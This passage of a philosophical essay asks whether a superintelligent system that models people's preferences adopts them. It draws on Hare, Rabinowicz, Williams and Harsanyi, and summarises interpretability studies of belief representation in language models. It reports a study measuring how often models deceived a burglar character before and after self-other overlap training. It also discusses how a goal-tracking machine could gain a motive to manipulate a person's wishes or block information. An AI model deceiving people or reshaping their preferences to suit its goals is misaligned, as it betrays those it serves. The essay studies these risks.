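The programmers of a machine that sends the boat might give it the goal "satisfy whatever Ana wants", which refers to her wishes by description, and leave it to find out what they are. Or they might copy her present wish into its goals as "get Ana to the far bank", like the programmer who wrote "keep the yard open" into a machine.

Petersen explains descriptive goals with an example from Bostrom, in which a machine has to realise the values described in a letter inside a sealed envelope. The machine does not know the letter's contents, so it studies the writer and guesses. In the meantime it has a reason to be careful, because hurting people would probably go against the values in the letter. Its guesses improve, but Bostrom writes that "Learning does not change the goal", only the machine's beliefs about it.

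Petersen gives a formula for a machine of this type, which scores a possible outcome w as follows:

Û(w) = Σ Uᵢ(w) × P(ν(Uᵢ) | w)

Each Uᵢ is a candidate utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Here, ν(Uᵢ) stands for the claim that Uᵢ correctly describes what Ana wants. P is the probability that the machine assigns to that claim if the outcome is w. The machine's score for an outcome is therefore an average of the candidates' scores, weighted by these probabilities.

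Suppose, for example, that one candidate gives 10 points if Ana is on the far bank tonight and 0 if she is at home, and a second does the reverse. If the machine is 90% sure that the first is correct, wherever Ana ends up, taking her across scores 9 and leaving her at home scores 1, so it sends the boat. Then Ana's daughter phones to say she is coming to visit, and Ana decides to stay in. The machine's confidence in the first candidate falls to 5%. Taking Ana across now scores 0.5 and leaving her at home scores 9.5, so the machine calls the boat back, still with the goal of satisfying whatever Ana wants.

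A machine with the copied goal hears the same telephone call and still scores the far bank at 10. It has learned only that Ana will be harder to move. It has a reason to persuade her, and it would have had a reason to block the call.

In the functional sense, both machines want to get Ana across while she wants to go. But the machine with the descriptive goal wants it much as the chess program AlphaZero, which Petersen discusses, wants to keep its queen. AlphaZero started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself that a queen is worth more than a knight, and will still give up the queen if that wins the game. The test of adoption, as with the boatyard, is whether the system's wish would outlast Ana's. Only the copied wish passes this test, unless Hare was right that fully knowing a preference already means acquiring it.

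Petersen would probably call this test too strict. He accepts that the envelope machine learns new final values, meaning things it wants for their own sake, because it is filling in the details of a vague goal rather than just finding means to a precise one. On his view, getting Ana across becomes part of what the system ultimately wants. But the wish is still tied to her. The system must keep track of which wishes are Ana's and which are her neighbour's, or it will not know what to change when one of them has second thoughts. Keeping them separate is the opposite of what premise 4 requires, which is a mind where people are no longer distinct.

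How well a descriptive goal tracks a person's wishes depends on its wording. If Ana writes her wishes in a letter on Monday and changes her mind on Tuesday, a machine whose goal is to carry out the letter should keep doing what she wanted on Monday. Only a goal that refers to what she currently wants will track the change. An engineering shortcut could have the same effect as a badly worded goal. Working out what someone would want after long reflection takes a lot of computing, so a designer might have the machine do it once, store the answer and never check with the person again. The machine would then behave as if it had copied the wish.

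A goal that does follow Ana's wishes brings back the danger Muehlhauser and Helm saw, since changing people's wishes may be easier than fulfilling them. The probabilities in the formula depend on the outcome, which includes Ana's wishes, so persuading her to stay where she is would score highly and save the cost of a boat. Petersen calls this sort of thing "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. People do it when they decide they never wanted something they can't have. A machine that had copied her earlier wish would gain nothing by changing her mind, because its score does not depend on what she thinks. So the arrangement that avoids adoption gives the machine a motive to interfere with Ana, which its designers would need to prevent some other way.

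### How language models keep beliefs apart

Language models are a long way from a singleton, but researchers can look inside them to check whether they represent a character's beliefs separately from the facts of a story. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) describes an early attempt with Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, to predict whether an all-knowing reader would believe a statement about the milk and whether Noor would.

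Zhu and colleagues could read the reader's view from many attention heads, but they could read Noor's from only a small group in the middle layers, with an accuracy of over 80%. They then shifted the model's activity in the direction that represented Noor holding a false belief. The model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The shift seems to have biased that model towards one kind of answer more than it improved its grasp of what Noor believes.

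Zhu and colleagues treat the all-knowing reader's view as the model's own belief, which is debatable. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a language model as starting with no commitment to any particular set of beliefs and working out from the text what sort of author would have written it. Given the opening of an argument that rutabagas are sentient, a good model continues it as someone who believed that would. The model may keep track of what is true in Noor's café as one more point of view, without needing to believe in the café.

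*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) surveys later findings that suggest representations of belief become more reliable as models get larger and after they are trained to follow instructions. The representation of the all-knowing view is fairly stable when someone rewords the prompt, but that of the character's belief is less stable, even when the rewording shouldn't matter.

Two studies from 2026 look at how models keep someone's beliefs separate from reality. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) told several models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. They looked for small parts of the model's internal activity that controlled its answers, and tested them by swapping those parts between prompts. The part that held the colour, which they call a slot, did not distinguish belief from reality. A swap trained to change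 the model's answer about Anna's belief also changed its answer about the real cup, with 87% to 95% of its full effect. The distinction depended on another part, which they call a router, that selects either Anna's colour or the true one when the model reaches the question. Swapping the router switched the model's answer from one of these colours to the other in every case, without bringing in a colour from the other prompt.

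This looks rather like Leslie's proposal for children, in which pretend and serious thoughts use the same code and a separate marker distinguishes them. Such an arrangement can fail, as it did when Steele and colleagues removed the reality router from OLMo-2-7B. The model's accuracy about the real cup fell from 100% to about 2%, and its answers shifted towards Anna's false belief. Errors in the intact models tended to go the other way, with smaller models often treating characters as if they knew the truth. Asked simply what colour the cup was, the intact models usually gave the real one. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states should be called a belief.

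The other study, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), suggests that part of this machinery is not specific to minds. In one of its stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. The study also used a short Python program that copies a list and then changes the original. In Qwen2.5-14B, one group of attention heads detected that a record no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. The first group was largely the same for Alice's belief, the photograph and the program. The effects of individual heads in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with their effects in the photograph stories and at 0.87 with their effects in the code. Signals taken from the photograph stories changed the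 model's answers about beliefs slightly more than signals from the belief stories did.

Qwen seems to handle Alice's outdated belief much as it handles an outdated photograph. That fits the idea that a model can copy a belief without adopting it, since a person can keep an old photograph of a truck without thinking the truck is still there. But the stories were simple and had only two possible answers. Sahin and colleagues did not rule out other mechanisms specific to beliefs, and they did not test whether the model could keep Alice's belief separate from a different belief held by Bob, which a singleton would have to do for billions of people.

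A larger gap is that all three experiments test only beliefs, where the case that a model adopts what it represents was already weak. None tests whether a model that acts on someone's desire keeps that desire separate from its own goals.

### Training that reduces the difference

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to make models represent themselves and others more alike. They took the idea from neuroscience studies that found more overlap, in unusually altruistic people, between brain responses to their own distress and to other people's. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, "you" have the goal of stealing an item and must suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob has that goal and you must suggest a room to Bob. Training reduced the average squared difference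 between the model's internal activity on the two prompts, measured at one layer.

In the test scenario, the model and Bob, a burglar, both want an expensive object, but only the model knows where it is. Bob asks which room to try. Carauleanu and colleagues counted the model's answer as deceptive if it sent him to the room with the cheap object. They also checked whether the trained models could still identify where Bob thought an object was when he had seen it somewhere other than its actual location.

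| Model | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers after training | Correct about Bob's belief after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% | 100% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 95.2% |

Telling the models to be honest had made almost no difference. The training also carried over to a treasure hunt outside the training data. There, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but Mistral-7B still deceived him more than 99% of the time.

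On one reading, the models came to treat Bob's desire more like their own while keeping his beliefs separate, the same split as at the bridge. The experiment can't establish this, because the scene gives Bob and the model the same desire from the start and so can't show the model acquiring one from him. The training prompts also closely resemble the test, so the models may simply have learned to give Bob the answer they would give themselves. A better test would be to give Bob a wish that the model lacked, have him abandon it, and check whether the model still pursued it. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that future training could make a model's representations of its own preferences and its user's overlap more. If that worked, it might be a way to produce adoption deliberately.

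Adoption might also happen without anyone intending it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports an experiment on ten models from three families, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. The training text was a set of brief first-person reactions, all written from one of six core beliefs about the self. According to the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, core beliefs such as being worthless or unlovable shape how people react, what they notice and whether they try. The models then answered a questionnaire developed by clinicians. Their answers moved 14 to 24 percentage points towards the trained belief on every part that the training had not covered, and a generally more negative or positive tone did not explain the shift.

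We can't tell from questionnaire answers whether the model now has the belief or has only learned to play a character who does (or whether such a character could itself be a subject). But the result matters for how a singleton learns about people. In the bridge example, the system's own evidence kept it from sharing Ana's mistake because it learned of her belief from a record about her. A system trained on her diary, which is written in the first person, might not have that protection.

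## Hare's argument that fully knowing a preference means acquiring it

A machine with the goal "satisfy whatever Ana wants" can send her a boat without adopting her wish for one in any lasting sense. R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) contains the strongest argument that a machine with complete knowledge of Ana would adopt her wish. Hare held that nobody can fully know what another person wants without acquiring a matching preference. If he was right, a system with a good enough model of Ana would acquire preferences matching hers, whatever its programmers intended. Premise 3 would then follow from the first two premises, at least for desires.

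### The archangel

Hare taught moral philosophy at Oxford and hoped to show that moral questions have rational answers. In his view, a moral judgement such as "you ought to visit your mother" works more like a command and does not describe the world. A person who sincerely accepts it wants the visit to happen. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, points out that this view is in tension with Hare's hope for rational answers. If moral judgements express desires, and people desire different things, two people could agree about all the facts, make no mistake in logic and still disagree about what ought to happen. Hare's solution depends on what someone with unlimited knowledge would come to want.

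He called this imaginary thinker the archangel. *Philosophers*, a profile of Hare, quotes him as saying it has "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses". It works out the right action afresh in every case. The "proles", at the other extreme, follow simple rules such as "don't lie" because they have little time and would otherwise find excuses for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that the two represent ways of thinking, and that each of us moves between them. A superintelligent singleton would be the first real candidate for thinking like the archangel all the time.

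The archangel has to respect universalizability, which requires anyone who makes a moral judgement about one situation to make the same judgement about every situation exactly like it, whoever occupies which role. In an earlier book, Hare illustrated this with three men and two debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison debtors. B may decide to have A locked up, but if he says that he *ought* to, he must also accept that C ought to lock him up, which he is unlikely to want. Even if B had no debts, his judgement would also cover the imaginary case in which he is in A's position. For Hare, that means imagining that he has A's body, character, beliefs and desires as well as A's debt.

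### From knowing a preference to having one

Universalizability makes B think about being A, but it doesn't determine what B will then want. Hare therefore needs a second principle, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard later named Conditional Reflection. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, states it precisely. If I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, I must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. B knows that he would hate going to prison if he were in A's position, so he must now be as strongly against going to prison in that imagined case as A is. Rønnow-Rasmussen explains that B really has this preference now, although it concerns a hypothetical situation.

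Hare thought the principle followed from the meaning of "I". He argued that to call somebody "I" is partly to express more concern for that person's preferences than for other people's. Suppose a man watching guards mistreat a prisoner is told that he is about to take the prisoner's place, with the prisoner's preferences. If he shrugged, we would suspect he hadn't understood that he would be the next victim.

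Rabinowicz suggests that the principle may be better understood as a standard of rationality for people who trust themselves and are of one mind. He compares it with Bas van Fraassen's principle about beliefs, on which someone who knows what they would believe in a certain situation must already believe it conditionally on that situation. A bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks van Fraassen's principle a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A similar argument might work for preferences, but only where the situation has some chance of arising. B has no chance of becoming exactly A, so the bookmaker can't exploit him in the cases that matter to Hare.

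### The professor's bicycle

In Rabinowicz's main example, a professor has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, without fixing a time, and the department secretary phones to say they are already waiting. The weather is beautiful and the professor wants to cycle to work, but the students want him to drive because that is quicker. Rabinowicz gives each preference a number, positive if it favours cycling and negative if it opposes it.

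| Situation | The professor's place in it | Preference about cycling |
|---|---|---|
| s1 (actual) | His own | +4 |
| s2 (imagined) | John's | −3 |
| s3 (imagined) | Mary's | −2 |

The professor's preference (+4) is stronger than either student's (−3 and −2) but weaker than both combined, so the profile adds up to −1, an average of −1/3 per person. Preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that best satisfies everybody's preferences taken together, therefore implies that he should drive.

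This sum assumes that one scale can measure different people's preferences, which Hare largely took for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this with a case in which one person feels like doing something but, for no compelling reason, doesn't do it, while another does it without having felt any wish to. The question of which person has the stronger preference may have no answer, in which case even an archangel could not place the two preferences on one scale.

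When the professor imagines being John and then being Mary, he acquires, by Conditional Reflection, a preference of −3 and another of −2, so all three preferences are now his. Hare's example was a driver who wants to park where a bicycle is standing. If the bicycle is the driver's, he weighs the nuisance of moving it against the nuisance of not parking. If it belongs to someone else, full knowledge of the owner's preference gives the driver a matching one, and he can weigh the two in the same way. Hare concluded that conflicts between people, however many are involved, "reduce themselves, given full knowledge of the preferences of others, to intrapersonal ones". Premise 4 requires the same step for the whole world. Bernard Williams used the name "World Agent" for an imagined observer who takes that step.

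### The No-Conflict Problem

G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson found a gap in this argument that Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem. The driver who owns the bicycle has two wishes about the same parking space, but the professor's three preferences are about different situations. He prefers to cycle in the actual situation and not to cycle in two imaginary ones, where he is the person waiting. If he gets on his bicycle, he satisfies the first preference and frustrates neither of the others, because nothing has happened in the imaginary situations. Someone who wants an umbrella if it rains and sunglasses if it doesn't has no conflict to resolve either.

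Universalizability can create a conflict, since the professor has to prescribe the same action for all three situations. Hare's method was to take one preference, extend it to the other situations and check whether it outweighs the preferences already there. With only John waiting, this gives the utilitarian answer, because the professor extends his +4 to the situation in which he is John, where it outweighs the −3. With Mary there as well, the +4 outweighs the −3 in one imaginary situation and the −2 in the other, and the professor's preference prevails because the method never adds the students' preferences together. A thousand students at −3 each would be overruled in the same way, although the total, including the professor's +4, would be −2,996. A singleton that used this method would always side with whoever felt most strongly, however many people disagreed.

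Persson proposes that the professor pretend not to know which of the three situations is actual and treat them as equally likely. Cycling then has an expected value of (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or −1/3, so he drives. This device is the veil of ignorance, which John Rawls and John Harsanyi had made famous. Hare rejected it because he wanted moral reasoning to use all the relevant facts, and the professor knows who he is. Rabinowicz adds that a conclusion drawn from a pretence is only a pretence. A superintelligence could easily do the calculation, but it would be working out what to do if it lacked knowledge it has.

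The philosopher Krzysztof Saja proposed the opposite pretence, that all three situations are real. Rabinowicz (2010), in *Odwracanie ról* ("Role Reversals"), replies that pretending to know something false is no better than pretending not to know something true. Even then, the preferences would be about different situations. Hare had suggested treating the other roles as vivid dreams that one person has in turn. But a man who dreams that he is a prisoner may long for release in the dream but care much less when he thinks about it awake, in which case Conditional Reflection would fail.

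### Changing preferences as little as possible

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg developed a solution that involves no pretence. A moral judgement must be uniform, so the professor has to replace (+4, −3, −2) with a profile of the form (x, x, x). He should choose the x that changes his preferences least, just as someone revising their beliefs should give up no more of them than necessary.

Which change is smallest depends on how one measures the distance between two profiles. The ordinary measure, Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The professor is therefore looking for the x that makes

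(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)²

as small as possible. That happens when the differences themselves add up to zero, so 4 − 3 − 2 − 3x = 0 and x = −1/3. The same reasoning gives the average for any number of people, which is the result preference utilitarians want.

City-block distance adds up the differences without squaring them. For three people, the closest uniform profile then uses the middle number instead of the average. In Rabinowicz's example, (+6, 0, −3), the average is +1 but the closest uniform profile is (0, 0, 0). Moving everyone to 0 takes changes of 6, 0 and 3, a total of 9, while moving everyone to +1 takes changes of 5, 1 and 4, a total of 10. Replacing the 6 with 6,000 would leave the answer at 0. With two people there may be no single answer, since every number from −2 to +3 is equally close to (+3, −2). A third measure counts only the largest change.

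| Measure of distance | Result for (+4, −3, −2) | Result for (+6, 0, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −1/3 | +1 |
| City-block | −2 | 0 |
| Largest change only | +1/2 | +1 1/2 |

On the third measure, the professor ought to cycle. All three measures are impartial, because their results don't depend on which number belongs to whom, so impartiality gives no reason to choose one over another. City-block distance amounts to majority voting when an odd number of people are each for or against something, since the middle number is always on the majority's side. Someone who already thinks that strong preferences should count for more has a reason to prefer Euclidean distance, but that view is much of what the argument was supposed to prove. The result puzzles Rabinowicz for a different reason. Squaring gives extra weight to large changes, which looks like a concern for fairness between people,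 yet utilitarians care only about the total.

The case for minimal change is also weaker for preferences than for beliefs. A person who gives up a belief gives up something they take to be true, but giving up a preference involves no obvious equivalent loss. Rabinowicz suggests that large changes of preference may be harder to bring about than small ones. A machine that could rewrite its own goals would not have that difficulty.

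### Extending every preference at once

Daniel Elstein suggested to Rabinowicz a solution closer to Hare's original idea. The professor extends all three preferences to all three situations at once, so in each situation he has preferences of +4, −3 and −2. These do conflict, and they add up to −1 every time. He can accept all three because each is a judgement about only one aspect of the case. He ought to cycle insofar as he wants to, and he ought not to insofar as he would object in John's place. Philosophers call such judgements pro tanto, meaning that each keeps its weight even when others outweigh it.

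This solution helps the absorption argument most, because John's wish becomes a consideration the professor himself has about the actual situation. But Rabinowicz doesn't know what justifies the first step. The professor's final judgement must be universal, but it is unclear why each preference that goes into it must be too.

Hare also allowed people to avoid the procedure by declining to make moral judgements. A machine that predicted everyone but made no moral judgements could acquire billions of preferences about imaginary situations and never add them up. In *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, Elstein (2013) defends Hare's route to utilitarianism and tries to rule out this option. He argues, following Kant, that universalizability is an unavoidable condition of being an agent. If that is right, it presumably applies to a singleton too.

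### Who "I" refers to

Zeno Vendler thought that when the professor imagines being John, he imagines the same situation from another point of view, so there is no gap to fill. On his view, nothing in either man's experience is labelled "I", and the word stands for an empty frame that any set of experiences could fill. All three preferences are therefore about one situation and conflict in the ordinary way.

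Hare did not accept this help. He replied that a world in which he was Napoleon would be a different world from this one, though with the same general features. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he even thought he could consider being a stove or a mountain, but that there was no point because he could not care what happened to him in those situations. The encyclopedia questions whether "my being Napoleon" is a situation at all. If it were a possible situation like any other, it would be strange if logic determined what I must want about it.

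Rabinowicz finds Vendler's view attractive but thinks it hurts Hare's argument more than it helps. Conditional Reflection expresses self-concern. The professor should care now about what he would want if he broke his leg, because he would be the one lying there, and he can prepare by carrying a phone. But if "I" is an empty frame, imagining being John means imagining being a different person, and the professor's concern for himself does not extend to that person. He can see exactly what John wants without acquiring a matching preference. Hare therefore has trouble either way, because if the imagined situation is a different one, the preferences don't conflict, and if it is the same one seen through John's eyes, the professor has no reason to acquire John's preference.

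Saja answered that calling someone "I" always brings self-concern with it. Rabinowicz thinks this is too easy. People normally use "I" for the person they are, so they have come to associate it with concern, but the association is psychological and they can resist it. He imagines a thief who says, without contradicting himself, that he would take the theft very hard if he were Jones, but that Jones means nothing to him. The thief has empathy without sympathy, like a chess player who simulates her opponent's reasoning without wanting him to win. Rabinowicz is not certain that he is right and Saja is wrong.

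The possibility of such a thief is a bigger problem for Hare's argument when the argument is applied to machines. Rabinowicz suggests that evolution could explain why people care what would happen to them even in situations they consider impossible, since they might be mistaken and it is safer to be prepared. A machine has no such history. If its designers gave it no self-concern of this kind, Conditional Reflection would not apply to it, however well it knew Ana.

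Hare could reply that such a machine would not fully know Ana until it felt what she feels, if it can feel anything. He wrote that someone who does not feel a preference as intensely as its owner has not fully represented the owner's situation. But a singleton that serves Ana needs to know what she wants and what she will do, and it isn't clear why it would have to feel her wishes to know either. People do not feel all of their own desires, some of which show only in how they think and act.

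### Sadists, fanatics and mistaken people

Some preferences seem wrong to acquire. A kind person may know that if she were a sadist, she would want to cause pain. As Rabinowicz points out, knowing this does not make her want the pain to happen, even in the imaginary case where she is the sadist. She judges the preference corrupt.

A singleton that reflected every preference would have to count the sadist's too. The victim's preference would usually outweigh it, but if 60 spectators each had a preference of +2 for a beating to continue and the victim had a preference of −100, the total would be +20. Hare was inclined to give weight to all preferences, including people's wishes about their neighbours' diets and sex lives.

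An exception for corrupt preferences would avoid this result, but it would weaken the case that the machine would adopt the preferences it models. To decide which preferences were corrupt, the machine would need values it had not acquired by modelling people. Knowing a preference would also no longer be enough to acquire it.

Letting people ignore preferences that they consider corrupt would also help fanatics. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) describes a Nazi so committed to his cause that he would prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be Jewish. Hare's earlier work had allowed such a man to escape his argument. But in *Moral Thinking*, a fanatic who fully imagines being one of his victims has to acquire the victim's wish to live at its full strength, and his own ideal is only one more preference to weigh against it. With the exception, the Nazi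 could ignore that wish if he considered it corrupt.

Mistaken preferences cause a different difficulty. Ana is about to step onto the footbridge with the rotten support, and the system imagines being in her place. It must either keep its inspection data in the imagined case or leave them out. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, argues that if people could always bring their own knowledge, Hare's method would give no plausible guidance on how to treat someone who is ignorant. Ana would turn back by herself if she knew about the support, but that doesn't show how to treat her when she doesn't know. If the system leaves its data out, it acquires her preference for the bridge together with her presumably much stronger preference for staying alive.

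Hare sometimes followed the philosopher Richard Brandt in counting extrapolated preferences, meaning what people would want if they had unlimited information, instead of their actual ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves a lot of room for paternalism, and that it may be impossible to determine what those preferences are. With this approach, the system would also acquire preferences that Ana does not have.

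### What a superintelligence would acquire

If all these objections failed, a superintelligence with a complete model of Ana would prefer, as strongly as she does, that the boatyard stay open in the case where the superintelligence itself is in her place. An archive that merely stored her wish would have no such preference. But the superintelligence is not in her place, so this preference alone would give it no reason to build a flood wall on the actual river. It would have that reason only if it went on to make a universal judgement, through Elstein's method or some other.

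The system would not acquire Ana's beliefs. Her mistaken confidence that the river won't flood again is part of the position it imagines, just as her age is.

It also would not become Ana, or lose track of the difference between her and her neighbour. Hare, in *A utilitarian approach*, denied that weighing people's interests against one another means ignoring the difference between persons. He wrote that utilitarians know perfectly well that they are dealing with different people: "They are not blind." His procedure requires a separate entry for each person, and only the total leaves out whose entry is whose. A total of −1 could come from (+4, −3, −2) or from (+1, −1, −1), so nobody could tell from the total alone who had wanted what.

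If Ana grew tired of boats, her position would change, and the system would have to imagine the new one. It might still have a preference about being the earlier Ana, but nobody would be in that position any more, so it would normally have no further reason to protect the yard. That could change if the system counted all preferences, including past ones about the future, as Hare is inclined to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if two people who want something for a day count for more than one, it seems arbitrary not to count one person twice for wanting it for two days. Ana's thirty years of wanting the yard could then outweigh her wish this morning to be rid of it. The system would go on protecting the yard after she had stopped caring about it, and would to that extent have adopted her old wish.

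## Combining everyone's preferences in one decision-maker

Ana wants a flood wall, and her downstream neighbour does not. A singleton that serves them both has to make one decision about the wall, and according to premise 4, a system that decides for everyone no longer keeps them distinct. Moral philosophers made much the same objection to utilitarianism decades ago, and their debate about the separateness of persons helps to show whether combining people's preferences also combines the people.

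### The impartial spectator and the World Agent

Most people will accept a loss at one time in their lives for a larger gain at another, as when they go to the dentist today to avoid toothache next year. Utilitarians think society should likewise accept a loss to one person if it brings larger gains to others. John Rawls, an American political philosopher, traced this extension to an imaginary impartial spectator who has perfect sympathy with everyone. The spectator experiences each person's desires as if they were his own, organises them into one system, and works out how best to satisfy it, much as a shopper decides how to spend a fixed sum of money. In a passage that Chappell and Meissner quote in *Separateness of Persons*, Rawls describes this as "conflating all persons into one" and charges that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He admitted that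 no classical utilitarian had clearly put it this way, though he thought some implied it.

Hare's archangel and the World Agent are both spectators of this sort. Williams (1985) traces the World Agent's reasoning in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. It puts itself in each person's position in turn and, if Hare was right about what full knowledge involves, acquires a matching preference each time. It ends up as a single individual with all the preferences in the world. It can correct those that rest on false information or muddled thinking, as anyone might correct their own, but it has no ethical ground for discounting the rest, however petty or cruel. It cannot assume any ethical principles in advance, because they have to be tested by reasoning at this level. It can therefore only compare how strong the preferences are and choose the outcome that the comparison favours, which makes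 it a utilitarian.

Williams thought the story becomes incoherent if we take it even slightly literally. He wrote that an individual with so many conflicting projects would be "in bad shape". Someone torn between travelling and saving money usually has other values that help settle how much each matters. The World Agent would need such values too, but it has acquired everybody's, and these also conflict. Ana, for example, thinks that livelihoods come before land, and her neighbour thinks the opposite. Williams concluded that the World Agent's preferences are "simply unintelligible unless they are understood to be the preferences of different people". He considered this a more basic objection than any complaint about how utilitarians treat people.

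### False descriptions and wrong trade-offs

Critics who appeal to the separateness of persons may therefore mean either that utilitarians argue from the false assumption that society is one big individual, or that utilitarianism permits the wrong trade-offs between people. Chappell and Meissner point out that many arguments for utilitarianism don't make that assumption, so refuting it doesn't refute the theory.

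The trade-offs can also be wrong when nobody has been fused. A tyrant could ruin one subject to entertain a thousand while knowing that they were all different people. Premise 4 depends on the complaint about fusion being right. If only the complaint about trade-offs is right, people may have good reason to fear a singleton that adds up their preferences, but it has not absorbed them.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

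In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the combining of preferences an exact form. Suppose that each person's preferences are consistent, including their preferences between gambles, and that the decision-maker's are too. Suppose also that the decision-maker is indifferent between two options whenever everybody else is. Harsanyi proved that the decision-maker must then rank the options by a weighted sum,

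W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Here u₁ is a number that represents how the first person ranks an option, w₁ is the weight the decision-maker gives that person, and n is the number of people. The proof assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is.

With two people and weights of 1, the decision about the wall might look like this:

| Option | Ana (u₁) | Neighbour (u₂) | W |
|---|---|---|---|
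| High wall | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Low wall | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| No wall | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The numbers come from choices between gambles. Ana's 5 means that she is indifferent between getting the low wall for certain and tossing a coin to decide between the high wall and none. Her neighbour's 5 means that he is indifferent between getting the low wall for certain and taking a gamble with a 4/7 chance of no wall and a 3/7 chance of the high one.

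To fill in the table, the system has to look up Ana's scores in its model of Ana and her neighbour's in its model of him. If Ana sells the yard and stops caring about the wall, her three scores become equal, say 3 each. The totals change to 4, 8 and 11, so the system builds nothing. A system that no longer recorded which preferences belonged to whom could not make this correction.

However, the choice depends only on the totals. The high wall scores 9 for her and 1 for the neighbour, while the low wall scores 5 for each of them. Both total 10, so the system has no reason to prefer either. The high wall's total would be the same if he had the 9 and she had the 1.

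The charge of fusion is therefore false as a description of this calculation. The system tracks whose preferences are whose until it adds them, and the addition does nothing to the people they came from, just as adding up the ages of everyone in a town does not combine the residents into one person. Rawls was right, however, that the final comparison ignores who gains and who loses.

Williams's objection does not apply to this system either, because the system stores the 9 and the 1 as the views of two people. They don't have to make sense as one individual's view of the high wall. The weights are part of the system's design, so it doesn't have to find them among the preferences it has collected. But this means the system does not want only what people want. Its rule for combining their wishes is a value of its own, which its builders chose and which Ana and her neighbour might both dislike.

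The labels also matter for extrapolated preferences. Nobody needs permission to correct their own mistaken wishes, so a World Agent that had made Ana's wishes its own could correct them freely. Williams noticed that this fits badly with the sympathy the World Agent was meant to have. If it imagines being Ana completely, it should imagine her mistakes too, but it ends up improving her. A system that keeps her wishes labelled as hers has to recognise that correcting them means overruling somebody else. Williams adds that a government which gave people what they would want if they knew more might leave them permanently discontented, because if they never lost their mistaken beliefs, they would never come to want what they had been getting.

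### Whether the sum permits wrong trade-offs

If Ana spends a hard winter learning to work in steel, she earns more afterwards, but if the high wall sends water onto her neighbour's fields, he is harmed and she benefits. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that using a person in this way ignores the fact that "his is the only life he has". Chappell and Meissner reply that the people who would benefit also have only one life each. They also cite the observation that, under Rawls's own theory, the wealthy must often make sacrifices without compensation.

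The complaint is harder to dismiss when large numbers of people are involved. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that very many people are enjoying, but leaving him there would put him through an hour of severe pain. Most people think he should be rescued however many are watching. A weighted sum implies that some number of viewers would be enough to justify leaving him there.

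Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, showed that refusing to add small benefits together can leave everyone worse off. Suppose we always prefer to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. A year has 525,600 minutes. In a community of 1,051,200 people, we face this choice once for each person and choose the year every time, so everyone gains one year. If we had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have gained about two years. This matters more for a singleton than for a bystander at a television station, because a singleton would make such small decisions constantly.

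Parfit himself suggested helping Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers. A decision-maker can do this by giving extra weight to people who have less. Suppose the numbers in the table measure how well off Ana and her neighbour would be, and the system adds the square roots of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves. The high wall now scores 4, the low wall about 4.5 and no wall about 3.8, so the system builds the low wall. (Harsanyi's theorem rules this formula out, so anyone who uses it has to give up one of his conditions.) The new formula changes the trade-offs, but the system still combines the same two sets of labelled preferences, so it merges Ana and her neighbour no more and no less than before.

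Williams also objected that some preferences should not enter the sum at all, and no formula of this kind answers that objection. He argued that the number of racists cannot be relevant to whether racism is acceptable, even when the sum comes out against them. Harsanyi excluded "antisocial" preferences from his calculations but, according to Williams, never explained how to define them.

### Whose scale measures everyone

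With equal weights, the system treats one unit on Ana's scale as equal to one unit on her neighbour's, but their preferences don't show that this is right. If the system doubles all the neighbour's scores, to 2, 10 and 16, the new scores still describe every choice he would make, including his choices between gambles. But the totals are now 11, 15 and 17, and the system leaves the river as it is. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, identifies this as a serious gap in Harsanyi's argument, because the same facts about people's preferences are compatible with many weights.

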